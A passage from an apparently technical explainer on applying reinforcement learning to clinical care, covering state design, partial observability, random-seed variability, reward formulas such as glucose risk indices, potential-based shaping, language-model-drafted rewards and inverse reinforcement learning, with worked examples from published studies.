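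The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how much data a particular hospital would need. It is also optimistic in assuming that the experimenter can try any action in any state at will. The way the requirement grows does carry over to practice. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and adding another five-level measurement takes a little over five times as much. The same theory shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. A method that needs far less data must therefore assume something about patients, and its results depend on how well that assumption holds.

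### One reading, several conditions

Even a detailed state contains only what the sensors measure, so patients in different conditions can produce the same state. This problem is called partial observability. (Many papers use "state" for the patient's true condition and "observation" for what the agent sees.) For example, the review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Wearable Sensors for Advanced Health Monitoring and Diagnosis* notes that the same rise in heart rate can reflect different levels of stress, depending on fitness, other illnesses and what the person is doing.

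Suppose a heart rate of 120 returns to normal within ten minutes in 95 per cent of cases if the patient was on the stairs, but in only 30 per cent if the patient was resting. If nine in ten of these readings come from the stairs, 88.5 per cent of all the readings return to normal, and the agent may well learn that they need no alert. Then the patient hurts a knee and stops using the stairs. Now only 30 per cent return to normal, although the patient's heart works as it did before.

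From the agent's perspective, the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to the next) have changed. This is called non-stationarity, and it makes old data misleading. A new drug that slows the heart, a change of job or the progress of the disease has the same effect. If the probabilities hold for only three months, only a quarter of the data in a year's records is usable.

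Recording the hidden cause often solves both problems. If the state includes activity, the knee injury changes which states the patient visits, but not the probabilities within each state. But each recorded cause adds another variable, so reducing partial observability this way leads to state explosion.

A gap in the readings is a clue to what the patient is doing, since people take a watch off to shower or charge it, and a sensor may lose contact during exercise. A common fix is to carry the last reading forward, but this makes a value from three hours ago look current.

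Measurement error alone can make a treatment policy much less effective. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) simulated cancer patients whose treatment depended on a blood marker. A policy trained on exact measurements kept the disease from progressing for an average of 50.4 months when measurements were exact, but only 33.0 months when the marker had random errors. A policy trained with random errors kept it from progressing for 44.5 months with errors and 45.9 months without them, which is 4.5 months less than the first policy achieved with exact measurements.

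### Grouping patients into clusters

The oldest remedy is to group similar patients and treat each group as one state. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas used this method in *ICU-Sepsis* to build a public test environment from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They described each patient by 47 measurements every four hours and used a clustering algorithm to group these descriptions. The environment has 716 states, three of which mark the end of a stay. Its 25 actions are the same five-by-five choice of fluid and blood-pressure drug that Sun and Tang's agents had.

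That is still 17,900 state-action pairs. The stays last about 13 steps on average, so the records contain roughly 226,000 decisions, an average of about 13 per pair. Choudhary and colleagues therefore allow an action in a state only if clinicians took it there at least about 20 times. If an agent picks any other action, the environment replaces it with a random allowed one.

With a cut-off of 20, the best possible policy saves 88 per cent of simulated patients, compared with 78 per cent for the clinicians' policy. Lowering the cut-off to five, which the 2018 AI Clinician study used, raises the best policy's figure to 96 per cent. Choudhary and colleagues consider that unreasonably high and suspect that the agent exploits rare actions that happened to turn out well.

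Some arithmetic makes their explanation plausible. Suppose a state has ten rarely used actions, and 78 per cent of patients survive whichever one they get. If clinicians tried each action on five patients, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one action would have a perfect record. With 20 patients each, the chance is 7 per cent. An agent that looks for the highest value will choose an action with a perfect record whenever there is one, even if the record is due to luck. When Choudhary and colleagues removed allowed actions at random, results varied more in the version with the lower cut-off, as we would expect if its best policy depended on a few chance results.

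Clustering assumes that everyone in a group responds to treatment in the same way. Riachi and colleagues point out that this is less believable with fewer clusters, but that adding clusters leaves less data in each. The grouping seems fairly stable here, since 30 repetitions from different random starting points gave environments with similar properties. Even with only 716 states, five common algorithms needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated stays to settle, 6 to 23 times the number of patients in the records, and the quickest ended up barely better than random treatment.

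Choosing treatments at random does as well in this environment as following the clinicians' policy, because the cut-off has already removed most of the bad choices. The environment is therefore useful for comparing algorithms but unsuitable for judging treatments, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using it to guide care.

### Letting a neural network fill the gaps

A neural network can estimate action values directly from the measurements. Training it on patients with a heart rate of 118 then also affects its estimate for a patient at 121, even if nobody in the records had the second patient's exact combination of readings. This assumes that patients with similar readings need similar care. The network will also produce an estimate for a patient unlike any in the records, and nothing in that estimate distinguishes it from one based on thousands of cases.

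Networks also make it practical to give the agent a memory. In a table, keeping the previous reading of each of the ten measurements would square the number of states, to about 95 trillion. A recurrent network instead compresses the history into a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates with each new reading. Developers usually train the network to reconstruct the history or predict what comes next, but neither task guarantees that the list keeps the information needed to choose a treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that even powerful sequence models could not accurately separate patients' states by risk of death.

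Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much such design choices matter. They applied a widely used form of deep Q-learning to the records of 7,956 patients with sepsis, with the same 25 kinds of action as ICU-Sepsis. They changed one reasonable choice at a time, retrained the agent, and compared how often each version recommended each dose.

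Leaving past treatment out of the state, as three earlier sepsis studies had done, had the largest effect. The agent then recommended the blood-pressure drug at every time step. Its average dose of the drug rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, and its average dose of fluid by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1.

Lu and colleagues explain convincingly how leaving earlier treatment out of the state can mislead the agent. Two patients may have the same blood pressure, although one has already received far too much fluid. Clinicians are likely to withhold further fluid from that patient, who is also likely to do badly because of the earlier excess. If the state omits the earlier fluid, withholding fluid appears to harm patients, and the agent learns to give more.

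Other differences had no medical explanation. Lu and colleagues swapped one common type of recurrent network for another, with no reason to expect either to work better, and the new agent gave fluid much more often. They also repeated the training, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights. The resulting policies had similar estimated values, but their doses of the blood-pressure drug varied widely, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing between them.

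The agents also behaved oddly at both ends of the severity scale. They were five to seven times more likely than doctors to give the blood-pressure drug to the least ill patients, and they rarely gave the highest doses to the most ill, for whom doctors commonly use them. Riachi and colleagues discuss a likely cause of the second error. Clinicians almost always treat severe sepsis aggressively, so the agent learns from records in which aggressive treatment often precedes a bad outcome, with almost no cases of milder treatment for comparison.

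The study covers only one algorithm and one database, and nobody knows which of the policies was best. Adding up the recommendations across all patients also hides how often two policies disagree about the same patient. Some disagreement is harmless if several doses work equally well. Even so, the available evidence gave developers no basis for choosing one of these policies over another, and each would have looked like an improvement on current practice.

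### What later studies found about random seeds

Later work supports the concern about seeds, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), agents chose doses in simulated early drug trials, and their rate of correct selection ranged from about 54 to 58 per cent depending on the seed. This spread was larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test cases. In the cancer simulation with the blood marker, by contrast, three seeds gave 48.3, 48.7 and 48.3 months.

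Such close agreement suggests that the score is reliable, but Lu and colleagues' agents also had similar scores and still recommended very different doses. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) also examined behaviour, and reports that agents with a guard against unfamiliar states consistently avoided those states across five seeds. This fits Lu and colleagues' suspicion that their agents varied because they had too few constraints.

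Five training runs, each with a different random seed, may not be enough to compare two methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of video-game benchmarks that compared average scores from five runs per game. More than half the time, a change that did nothing looked like an improvement. Some healthcare studies still use a single run. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) tested its agent on 365 simulated days but trained it only once, and acknowledges that another seed might have produced a better or worse policy.

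### Assuming a structure

Designers can leave the agent much less to learn by building in what they know about the problem. The remote-monitoring model of Tamizholi and colleagues is an extreme case. Because the best policy in that model is a threshold, the agent has to learn only four numbers, the chance of improvement and the cost under each of the two kinds of monitoring. The service supplies the cost of a critical event. If the chance of improvement is 0.2, 1,600 observed time steps are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 0.01. A thousand patients with one decision a day would provide that many in two days.

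The model has less to estimate because it pools every step under ordinary monitoring, whichever patient it came from and however ill that patient was. If frail patients improve half as often as the rest, the pooled estimate will mostly reflect the healthier majority, and more data won't correct it. The model also assumes that health moves one level at a time and that the service always knows the level. Somebody therefore has to combine glucose, heart rate, symptoms and missed readings into a single score first, and designing that score is then the hard part of describing the patient.

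### One agent per vital sign

Another way to shrink the table is to split it. Ten agents that each watch one measurement at five levels have 50 states between them instead of 9.8 million. This assumes that each measurement can be judged without the others.

*AI-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for real-time monitoring of physiological signals* (Shaik, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built on this plan, with separate agents for heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. At each step, an agent chooses one of five alert levels for the hospital's emergency team. The correct level comes from the Modified Early Warning Score, a table that hospitals use to grade vital signs. For example, a heart rate of 110 to 129 belongs to level 2. The agent earns 10 points if it picks the correct level and loses 1 to 4 points otherwise.

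The researchers trained and tested the agents on two public datasets of 15 people each, one recorded during everyday activities and the other during stress tests in a laboratory. Because the data are recordings, an agent's alerts cannot change the next heart rate. The paper's formal model allows an alert to affect the next state, but the paper doesn't describe how it would. The discounted value of the next state in the Bellman equation is therefore the same for all five alerts, and the best alert is the one with the highest immediate reward, which is the one in the table. This is true for any discount factor. The researchers found that some discount factors scored better than others, but those differences can only come from the training process.

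The task is therefore to sort one number into five bands whose limits are already known, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without error. The agents agreed with the table in 88.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 76 to 82 per cent for three other learning methods. Some of the disagreement may come from deliberate exploration. Shaik and colleagues recommend taking a random action in 10 to 20 per cent of steps, and an agent that had learned the table perfectly but explored at that rate would score between 84 and 92 per cent. Even so, it is hard to see why a monitor should choose alerts at random when the table already gives the right answer.

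The earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Timely Healthcare Interventions* (2023), reports the same problem with the temperature agent as the published version. The dataset and the table used different temperature units. The agent did poorly overall but earned high scores for four people, which shows that a high score is little evidence that the alerts made medical sense.

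Splitting the patient among three separate agents also has medical drawbacks. The heart-rate agent receives no information about movement, although the everyday-activity dataset contains it, so a heart rate of 120 triggers a level 2 alert whether the patient is climbing stairs or lying in bed. The separate agents also can't add together the scores for different vital signs, as hospitals normally do because several mild abnormalities at once can be more serious than any one of them.

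Reinforcement learning would have been more useful if alerts had affected what happened next. A nurse who answers an alert may change the treatment, and a nurse who has answered several false alerts may respond more slowly to the next one. An agent could learn to weigh these effects, but only from data or a simulator that includes them. A developer can check for them by predicting the next state twice, once with the action as an input and once without it. If including the action never improves the prediction, either the action has no effect or there are too few data to show one. Either way, an agent has nothing to learn about the consequences of its actions.

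### Checks that a reviewer can run

Visits are the easiest thing to check. For each state in the test records, the reviewer looks up the action the policy recommends and counts how many different patients received it in that state. Counting patients is better than counting decisions, because one long stay can include dozens of decisions. Twenty patients is a low minimum, because if 78 per cent of them survive, the standard error is still about 9 percentage points. With a neural network there are no separate states to count, but the reviewer can count the most similar patients instead, or train a model of clinicians' decisions and check how often the policy recommends something clinicians almost never did.

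The repeated training runs used to test the gaps between action values can also be used to test agreement between seeds. The developer needs at least ten runs, and preferably 20, and should report how often the resulting policies recommend the same action for the same patient. If one training run in ten goes badly wrong, there is a 59 per cent chance that five runs will include no bad run, and a 12 per cent chance that 20 runs will include none. Lu and colleagues suggest that where policies trained in many different ways give the same advice, clinicians can examine that advice by itself and test it with more established statistical methods.

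The reviewer should ask for agreement in rare states to be reported separately, because these states barely affect the overall figure. In the rough example of ten measurements, two policies could disagree in every state with six or more abnormal readings and still agree on 99.4 per cent of all decisions. Useful groups to examine are the most and least ill patients, patients who have just changed medication, and periods when a sensor was missing. For a mobile patient, the reviewer can also give the agent the same heart rate at rest and on the stairs and check whether its action changes.

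It also helps to check which inputs the policy uses. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy that achieved the best possible survival in ICU-Sepsis and then removed inputs one at a time. The policy depended mainly on the doses a patient had already received and much less on the patient's condition, which could not be seen from the survival figure alone. The benchmark may have contributed to this, since the policy receives only the average measurements of each cluster, and past doses could be enough to tell many clusters apart.

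Gross also has a way to examine rare states without building the full table. The software starts from the patient's first state and follows only the actions the policy would take, so it includes only the states the policy can reach. It can then calculate probabilities that are exact for the model, such as the chance that a patient ever enters a dangerous state. Where the model is based on only a handful of patients, these probabilities are no more reliable than that data. If the policy often leads patients into states with so little data, the developer needs more data, a simpler description of the patient, or a rule that passes the decision to a clinician.

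## Writing the reward

Whoever writes the reward decides what counts as good care, because the agent is trained only to maximise that reward. The designer can reward the final outcome, measurements along the way, or a weighted mix of the two, though most of the difficulty with a mix is in choosing the weights. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes how healthcare projects usually use a mix, with short-term rewards based on severity scores and long-term rewards based on survival or recovery.

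### Rewarding the outcome

For a patient in intensive care, the designer might give the agent 100 points for survival, take away 100 for death, and give nothing in between. This reward scores something the patient wants, but it is sparse. If the agent decides every hour, an 80-hour stay contains 80 decisions and only one nonzero reward, at the end. Patients can also survive poor care or die despite excellent care, depending on how ill they are, so the agent needs data from a great many stays to learn which decisions helped.

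The reward's designer also has to decide how long to keep counting deaths. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, count only deaths in intensive care. They argue that penalising an agent for a death 60 days after discharge could teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. But a patient who leaves intensive care too early and dies on the ward then counts as a success.

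The problem is much worse at home. Suppose a person with diabetes has one hospital admission a year. An insulin pump that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 in that time, so the agent gets only one informative event for all of them. Even with the 400-hour look-ahead from the earlier examples, an admission three months after a decision counts for less than half a per cent of its full value.

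### Rewarding measurements along the way

A dense reward gives the agent a number at nearly every step. In intensive care, designers often use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a score that rises as organs fail, and reward the agent when the score falls. In diabetes, they can reward each glucose reading in the target range. Both rewards are proxies and may not closely match what the patient wants. Xu and colleagues checked existing intermediate rewards against their records and found that the totals did not track mortality well.

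Time in range also ignores how far outside the range a reading is. A glucose of 69 and a glucose of 40 both earn nothing, although the second can cause a seizure. Simulator studies therefore often use a risk index by the diabetes researcher Boris Kovatchev, which *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* gives as

$$f(g) = 1.509\left[(\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381\right], \qquad \text{risk}(g) = 10\, f(g)^2$$

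where $g$ is glucose in milligrams per decilitre. The reward is the negative of the risk. The logarithm corrects for the lopsided glucose scale. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) explains, a rise from 180 to 250 looks more than three times as large as a fall from 70 to 50, but the two are about equally dangerous. The index gives them nearly the same increase in risk.

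The Magni risk function, a common alternative, has the same form but uses the constants 3.35506, 0.8353 and 3.7932, according to *Robust Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2023). It penalises low glucose more heavily.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Time-in-range reward | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 36.4 | 75.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| 70 | 1 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| 112 | 1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
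| 180 | 1 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 0 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 400 | 0 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

Choosing between Kovatchev's index and Magni's function is a medical judgement. A reading of 50 is as bad as one of 250 under Kovatchev's, and as bad as one of 400 under Magni's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) also tested rewards based on time in range and distance from a target, and found that Magni's function worked best and led to less hypoglycemia.

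Calculating a reward by hand at a few familiar values before training can reveal mistakes in the formula. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) prints Kovatchev's formula without the inner bracket, so that 1.509 multiplies only the logarithm term. The mistake may be only in the printed text, but an agent trained on that version would learn that risk is lowest at a glucose of 25, which is life-threatening.

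### Mixing the two

A composite reward adds interim rewards to a final one, so the designer must decide how much weight to give each part. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested how much this weighting matters. Their agents chose a ventilator's air pressure and oxygen concentration, using the records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions for covid-19. The interim reward tracked changes in how well the lungs exchanged gases. The final reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital.

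The researchers trained 69,120 models under six weightings of the reward's two parts, using a factor between 0.25 and 8. They evaluated each model with and without a limit on how far a setting could move at once, which made 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 performed well at first, but when the researchers rescored them under the other weightings, 44 per cent did poorly.

A policy that does well under only one set of weights is risky to rely on if nobody can justify those weights. Doing well under all six weightings is weaker evidence for a policy than failing is against it, because all six use the same reward components. Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to reward quality of life, but the records said too little about patients after discharge, so they used length of stay in intensive care instead. Changing the weights can't show whether length of stay was a good substitute.

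### How much a crisis has to cost

In the remote-monitoring model of Tamizholi and colleagues, a weight in the reward can change when intensive monitoring is worthwhile. At health level $h$, it is worthwhile when the expected saving, $\gamma(\lambda_i - \lambda_o)\,[V(h-1) - V(h+1)]$, exceeds the extra burden, $C_i - C_o$.

Suppose ordinary monitoring is free, so $C_o = 0$. A service that never intensified would then pay only the critical cost $C_c$, and at most once. The best policy cannot cost more than that, and no cost is negative, so every $V(h)$ lies between 0 and $C_c$. The difference in square brackets is therefore at most $C_c$, and intensive monitoring can pay only if

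$$\gamma(\lambda_i - \lambda_o)\,C_c > C_i$$

If the discount factor is 0.95, the difference in the chance of improvement is 0.1, and the critical cost is 10, the discounted expected benefit of intensifying is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95. This is less than an intensive cost of 1, so the agent never intensifies, even when the patient is one step from a crisis. Training would not reveal the problem, because this is the best policy for those costs. Raising the critical cost to 100 increases the benefit to 9.5, so the agent can intensify.

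Whether it does depends on the other numbers, since a patient who improves from level 1 to level 2 may still reach a crisis later. If the chance of improvement under ordinary monitoring is 0.2 and there are very many health levels, the expected cost at level 2 without intensive monitoring is about 85 per cent of the critical cost. Moving up to level 2 therefore avoids only about 15 per cent of the critical cost, and the agent starts to intensify monitoring only when the critical cost exceeds about 70. When the critical cost is 100, solving the equations shows that the agent monitors intensively at the five lowest levels.

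Only the ratios between costs matter, so multiplying every cost by ten would not change the best policy. A critical cost of 100 means one crisis is as bad as 100 time steps of intensive monitoring. If a step is a day and intensive monitoring means a daily phone call, the designer can ask patients and clinicians whether they would accept more than three months of daily calls to prevent one emergency. They can answer that much more easily than they can supply a value for $C_c$.

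### Rewarding improvement

Interim rewards that accumulate over time can also reward the agent for prolonging a patient's stay. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every hour the patient is stable and 100 for survival. Ignoring discounting, four stable days earn 96 points and eight earn 192, so keeping a stable patient in intensive care for four more days earns almost as much as the patient's survival. Xu and colleagues suspect that agents trained on existing composite rewards do something like this, which would be reward hacking.

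Potential-based shaping gives frequent feedback without this problem. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising that state is, and adds a bonus at each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is 10 for a stable patient and 0 for an unstable one, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent gains 9 points when the patient becomes stable, loses 1 for each step in which the patient stays stable, and loses 10 if the patient relapses. When a patient becomes stable and relapses at the next step, the discounted total is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, so the agent can't gain by repeating this cycle.

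The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Adding up the discounted bonuses gives

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

provided that the potential is zero once the episode has ended. Every potential except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The ranking of the actions stays the same, and so does the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

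Shaping can help the agent find the best policy faster, since it no longer has to wait until the end of the stay to learn that a decision helped. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy that an agent learns from a limited set of records. Shaping also doesn't correct a wrong final reward.

### Letting a language model write the reward

medR, a system built by Xu and colleagues, automates much of this work. A large language model receives summary statistics for every measurement in the records and selects the measurements that matter for the disease. It repeats the selection several times, and clinicians check the list chosen by majority vote. The model then writes several candidate rewards as code. Each contains a potential that is higher when the measurements are near normal, gives less weight to old readings, and shrinks as the stay goes on. Each also subtracts a penalty for treatment.

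The researchers chose among the candidates without trying them on patients. They calculated how well each candidate's total reward over a stay matched the patient's outcome, the freshness of the data, and improvement achieved with little treatment, then kept the one with the best balance of the three.

medR uses the shaping formula but leaves survival out of the reward, so there is no original policy for the guarantee to preserve. By the cancellation above, the total reward for a stay is the discounted potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first state and the penalties for treatment. An agent trained this way gains by getting the patient into good condition soon and with little treatment. Ordinary shaping sets the potential of the last state to zero, but medR must not, because then only the treatment penalties would depend on what the agent does, and the best policy would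 be to treat nobody.

Xu and colleagues tested medR on the records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis. The scores below are estimates from those records, and higher (less negative) is better. The medR row is for the version that used GPT-4.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
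| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate measurements only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Composite | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The researchers scored every policy with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the scores do not measure survival. A policy trained on survival alone may score poorly because it was trained for a different goal. In sepsis, medR's advantage over a plain organ-failure reward is small, with overlapping 95 per cent intervals. In dialysis, its interval runs from about −53 to −17, which includes the score of every other trained policy. Ventilation is the only task where medR clearly beat the three standard rewards. The study shows that a language model can draft a reasonable reward that clinicians can read, but it gives no evidence that more patients would live.

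### When the average improves and the sickest do worse

Outcome rewards can also encourage an agent to act before it knows enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical language model on three simulated tasks: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the intensity of blood-thinning treatment. At each turn, the agent either asks for one finding or commits to an action, which ends the case. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question. Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulators, so they could calculate the best sequence of questions for every case.

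They compared this outcome reward with a denser one that adds credit whenever an answer reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. They used the extra credit only in training and scored all agents on the outcome reward.

On the pain task, outcome-only training raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered the score for high-risk patients from 0.160 to 0.098. The agent went from asking 2.5 questions per case to 1.8, while the best procedure asks nearly four. With the denser reward, the average rose to 0.313 and the high-risk score was almost unchanged at 0.157. These figures are averages over three training runs, but only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the high-risk scores are very weak evidence. The 35 moderate cases provide better evidence. At least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score in 38 per cent of them with outcome-only training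 and in 67 per cent with the denser reward.

The prescription task shows how an average can hide harm to high-risk patients. After supervised training on good examples, the agent scored 0.318 across all 60 patients and 0.195 on the seven at high risk. Outcome-only reinforcement learning then raised the overall score to 0.431 but cut the high-risk score to 0.032. The loss to those seven patients lowered the average by 0.019, while the other 53 gained about 0.15 each. The denser reward didn't help here. With it, the agent scored 0.415 overall and 0.043 on high-risk patients. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

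The credit for informative questions also needs a weight, $\lambda$. In the blood-thinning task, an informative question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 on the paper's scale, which adds $0.33\lambda$ to the reward, while the penalty for asking subtracts 0.03. If $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.09, asking therefore increases the total reward even when the answer could not change the treatment.

| Weight on information | Questions per case | Average score | Score at high risk of clots |
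|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.091 | 0.446 |

Murphy and Saenz regard 0.1 as the best-calibrated weight because the best procedure asks three questions on these cases, but both scores were higher at 0.03. They attribute the good clot scores at low weights to an agent that treats aggressively without finding out much, which suits patients who need aggressive treatment. That explanation seems right, but at 0.1 the agent asked more questions without making better decisions overall. In this task, even perfect questioning beats the best fixed treatment by only 0.075, and the number of questions is only a proxy for careful work.

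### A larger penalty with a worse result

Raising a penalty does not always reduce the thing it penalises. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, simulated 200 patients for 30 days. Each day, the agent chose one of three antibiotics for each patient. The reward adds up the effect of treatment and subtracts penalties for resistance, expense and adverse effects. For half the simulated prescribers, the four weights are 1.9, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1. These don't rank the goals by importance, because the four parts are on different scales. The resistance penalty is

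$$R_{\text{resist}} = \eta\,(\rho_i + 20\,\rho_p^2)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria, $\rho_p$ is the average share across the ward, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term makes each prescribing decision answer for the other patients as well.

With $\eta$ at 0.4, the average resistant share on day 30 was 48.2 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent under random prescribing, and 48.2 per cent of infected patients were cured, compared with 32.9 per cent. The agent also learned to match the drug to the severity of the infection, but the designers had largely built this behaviour into the reward, which gives 15 extra points when a severe case receives the broad-spectrum drug and deducts 80 when a mild case does.

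Lee and Liu then trained separate policies with $\eta$ at 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy with the highest penalty produced the most resistance and the fewest cures. It almost never used the broad-spectrum drug, which Lee and Liu suggest made severe infections last longer and spread to more patients. The model's parameters support this. When there are few bacteria, the resistant ones grow at a net rate of about 0.45 a day. The broad-spectrum drug normally kills them at a rate of 0.50, so they decline, but the drug with the lowest penalty kills them at only 0.33, so they keep growing.

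This explains how the ward got worse, but not why an agent with a larger penalty on resistance would choose such a policy. Suppose each policy were the best for its own reward, and the high-penalty policy incurred more resistance. Its other rewards would have to at least offset the high penalty on that extra resistance. They would then more than offset the low penalty, so the same policy would also have outperformed the one chosen under the low penalty. Either the training fell short of the best policy, or the resistant share on day 30 is a poor measure of the penalty the agent incurred over the month. Since Lee and Liu trained only one policy for each setting, the result could also be due to chance. A designer who sees a similar result should repeat the training with different random seeds before adjusting the weights.

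### Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions

Clinicians weigh these goals against each other every day, so it is tempting to read the weights off their decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward under which the recorded decisions look like good choices. In one common version, the probability that a clinician takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}$$

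where $Q^*$ is the best action value under the candidate reward. A large $\alpha$ means that clinicians nearly always pick the best action. The algorithm then finds the rewards that make the recorded decisions most probable.

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used this version to infer seven weights from decisions about sedating patients and taking them off ventilators. A simpler method had failed to converge, partly because lengths of stay depended on factors such as bed shortages. The inferred weights suggested clinicians paid more attention to measures of stability, such as heart rate and breathing rate, than to measures of oxygen supply.

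Such weights describe what clinicians did, which may differ from what was best for patients. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* points out that the method assumes the recorded decisions were optimal. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) gives overtreatment as an example of an error in the records and attributes it mostly to diagnostic uncertainty and defensive practice. If doctors order an unnecessary treatment often enough, the inferred reward will assign value to the treatment itself.

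Good decisions can also mislead the method if the clinician had information that the records lack. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give an example in which doctors correctly choose treatment A for the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, the method infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest patient-by-patient adjustment to the reward that would make every decision look sensible. A large adjustment is a sign that something important may be missing, but it doesn't show what, and the approach assumes that the doctors were right.

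Infinitely many rewards would explain even a perfect record of perfect decisions equally well, because adding any shaping bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. These rewards may favour different decisions once the patients or the available treatments change. An alternative is to learn from comparisons, in which the algorithm receives two trajectories and a judgement of which was better. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) takes this approach with clinicians' written accounts of sepsis care. Neither patient in a comparison needs to have received the best treatment, but someone must still judge which one did better.

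### Whose weights

Tamizholi and colleagues suggest estimating the burden of monitoring by asking patients about their experience. Since only the ratio between the penalties for monitoring and for a crisis matters, a careful survey achieves little if an engineer guesses the penalty for a crisis. A survey of current patients will also miss those who left because the monitoring was too much for them. If the monitoring penalty includes staff time, the service should record staff time separately, so that a patient's preference for fewer phone calls isn't confused with a shortage of nurses.

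People also differ in what they value. In the antibiotic ward, Lee and Liu gave three groups of prescribers different weights but left the group out of the state, so the agent learned a single policy for the mix of groups. The same would happen with patients who disagree about how much monitoring is worth putting up with. To adapt to each patient, the agent needs that patient's preference in the state or a separate reward for that patient.

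Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, let the patient draw the reward. Their system, PAINT, displays a past glucose trace, and the patient sketches a line beneath it, from −1 where the insulin dosing went against the patient's goal to +1 where it served the goal. A neural network learns to predict the line and labels the rest of the patient's records. The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises, on average,

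$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - \left(\pi(s) - \pi_{\text{safe}}(s)\right)^2$$

Here $Q$ reflects the patient's preferences, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a policy trained beforehand to keep glucose risk low. The patient can adjust $\lambda$ with a slider. The second term pulls doses towards the safe policy but sets no absolute limit, so a high enough $\lambda$ could still lead to a dangerous dose.

Emerson and colleagues tested PAINT on three virtual patients, using simulated sketches. It achieved all the glucose levels they asked for, and its total risk was on average about 9 per cent lower than a conventional controller's with the same targets. One target was an average glucose of 200, well above the healthy range, and meeting it carried 65 per cent more risk than when the patient set no target. A patient who fears night-time lows might reasonably ask for somewhat higher glucose, so clinicians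 have to decide in advance how far the slider can go. The policy at the safe end of the slider also contains a value judgement, because Emerson and colleagues trained it on the Magni function, in which a glucose of 50 is as bad as one of 400.

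## Finding and blocking harmful ways to earn the reward

Every term in a reward formula can look sensible even when the highest-scoring course of treatment harms the patient. A reviewer can use the formula to score any given course, but can't tell from it which course scores highest, because that depends on how the patient responds to each dose and there are far too many courses to compare. With five possible doses and a decision every five minutes, an agent has $5^{288}$, or about $10^{201}$, possible sequences of doses in a single day. During training, the agent searches among these sequences and settles on a reward path, the series of states and actions through which it collects its reward.

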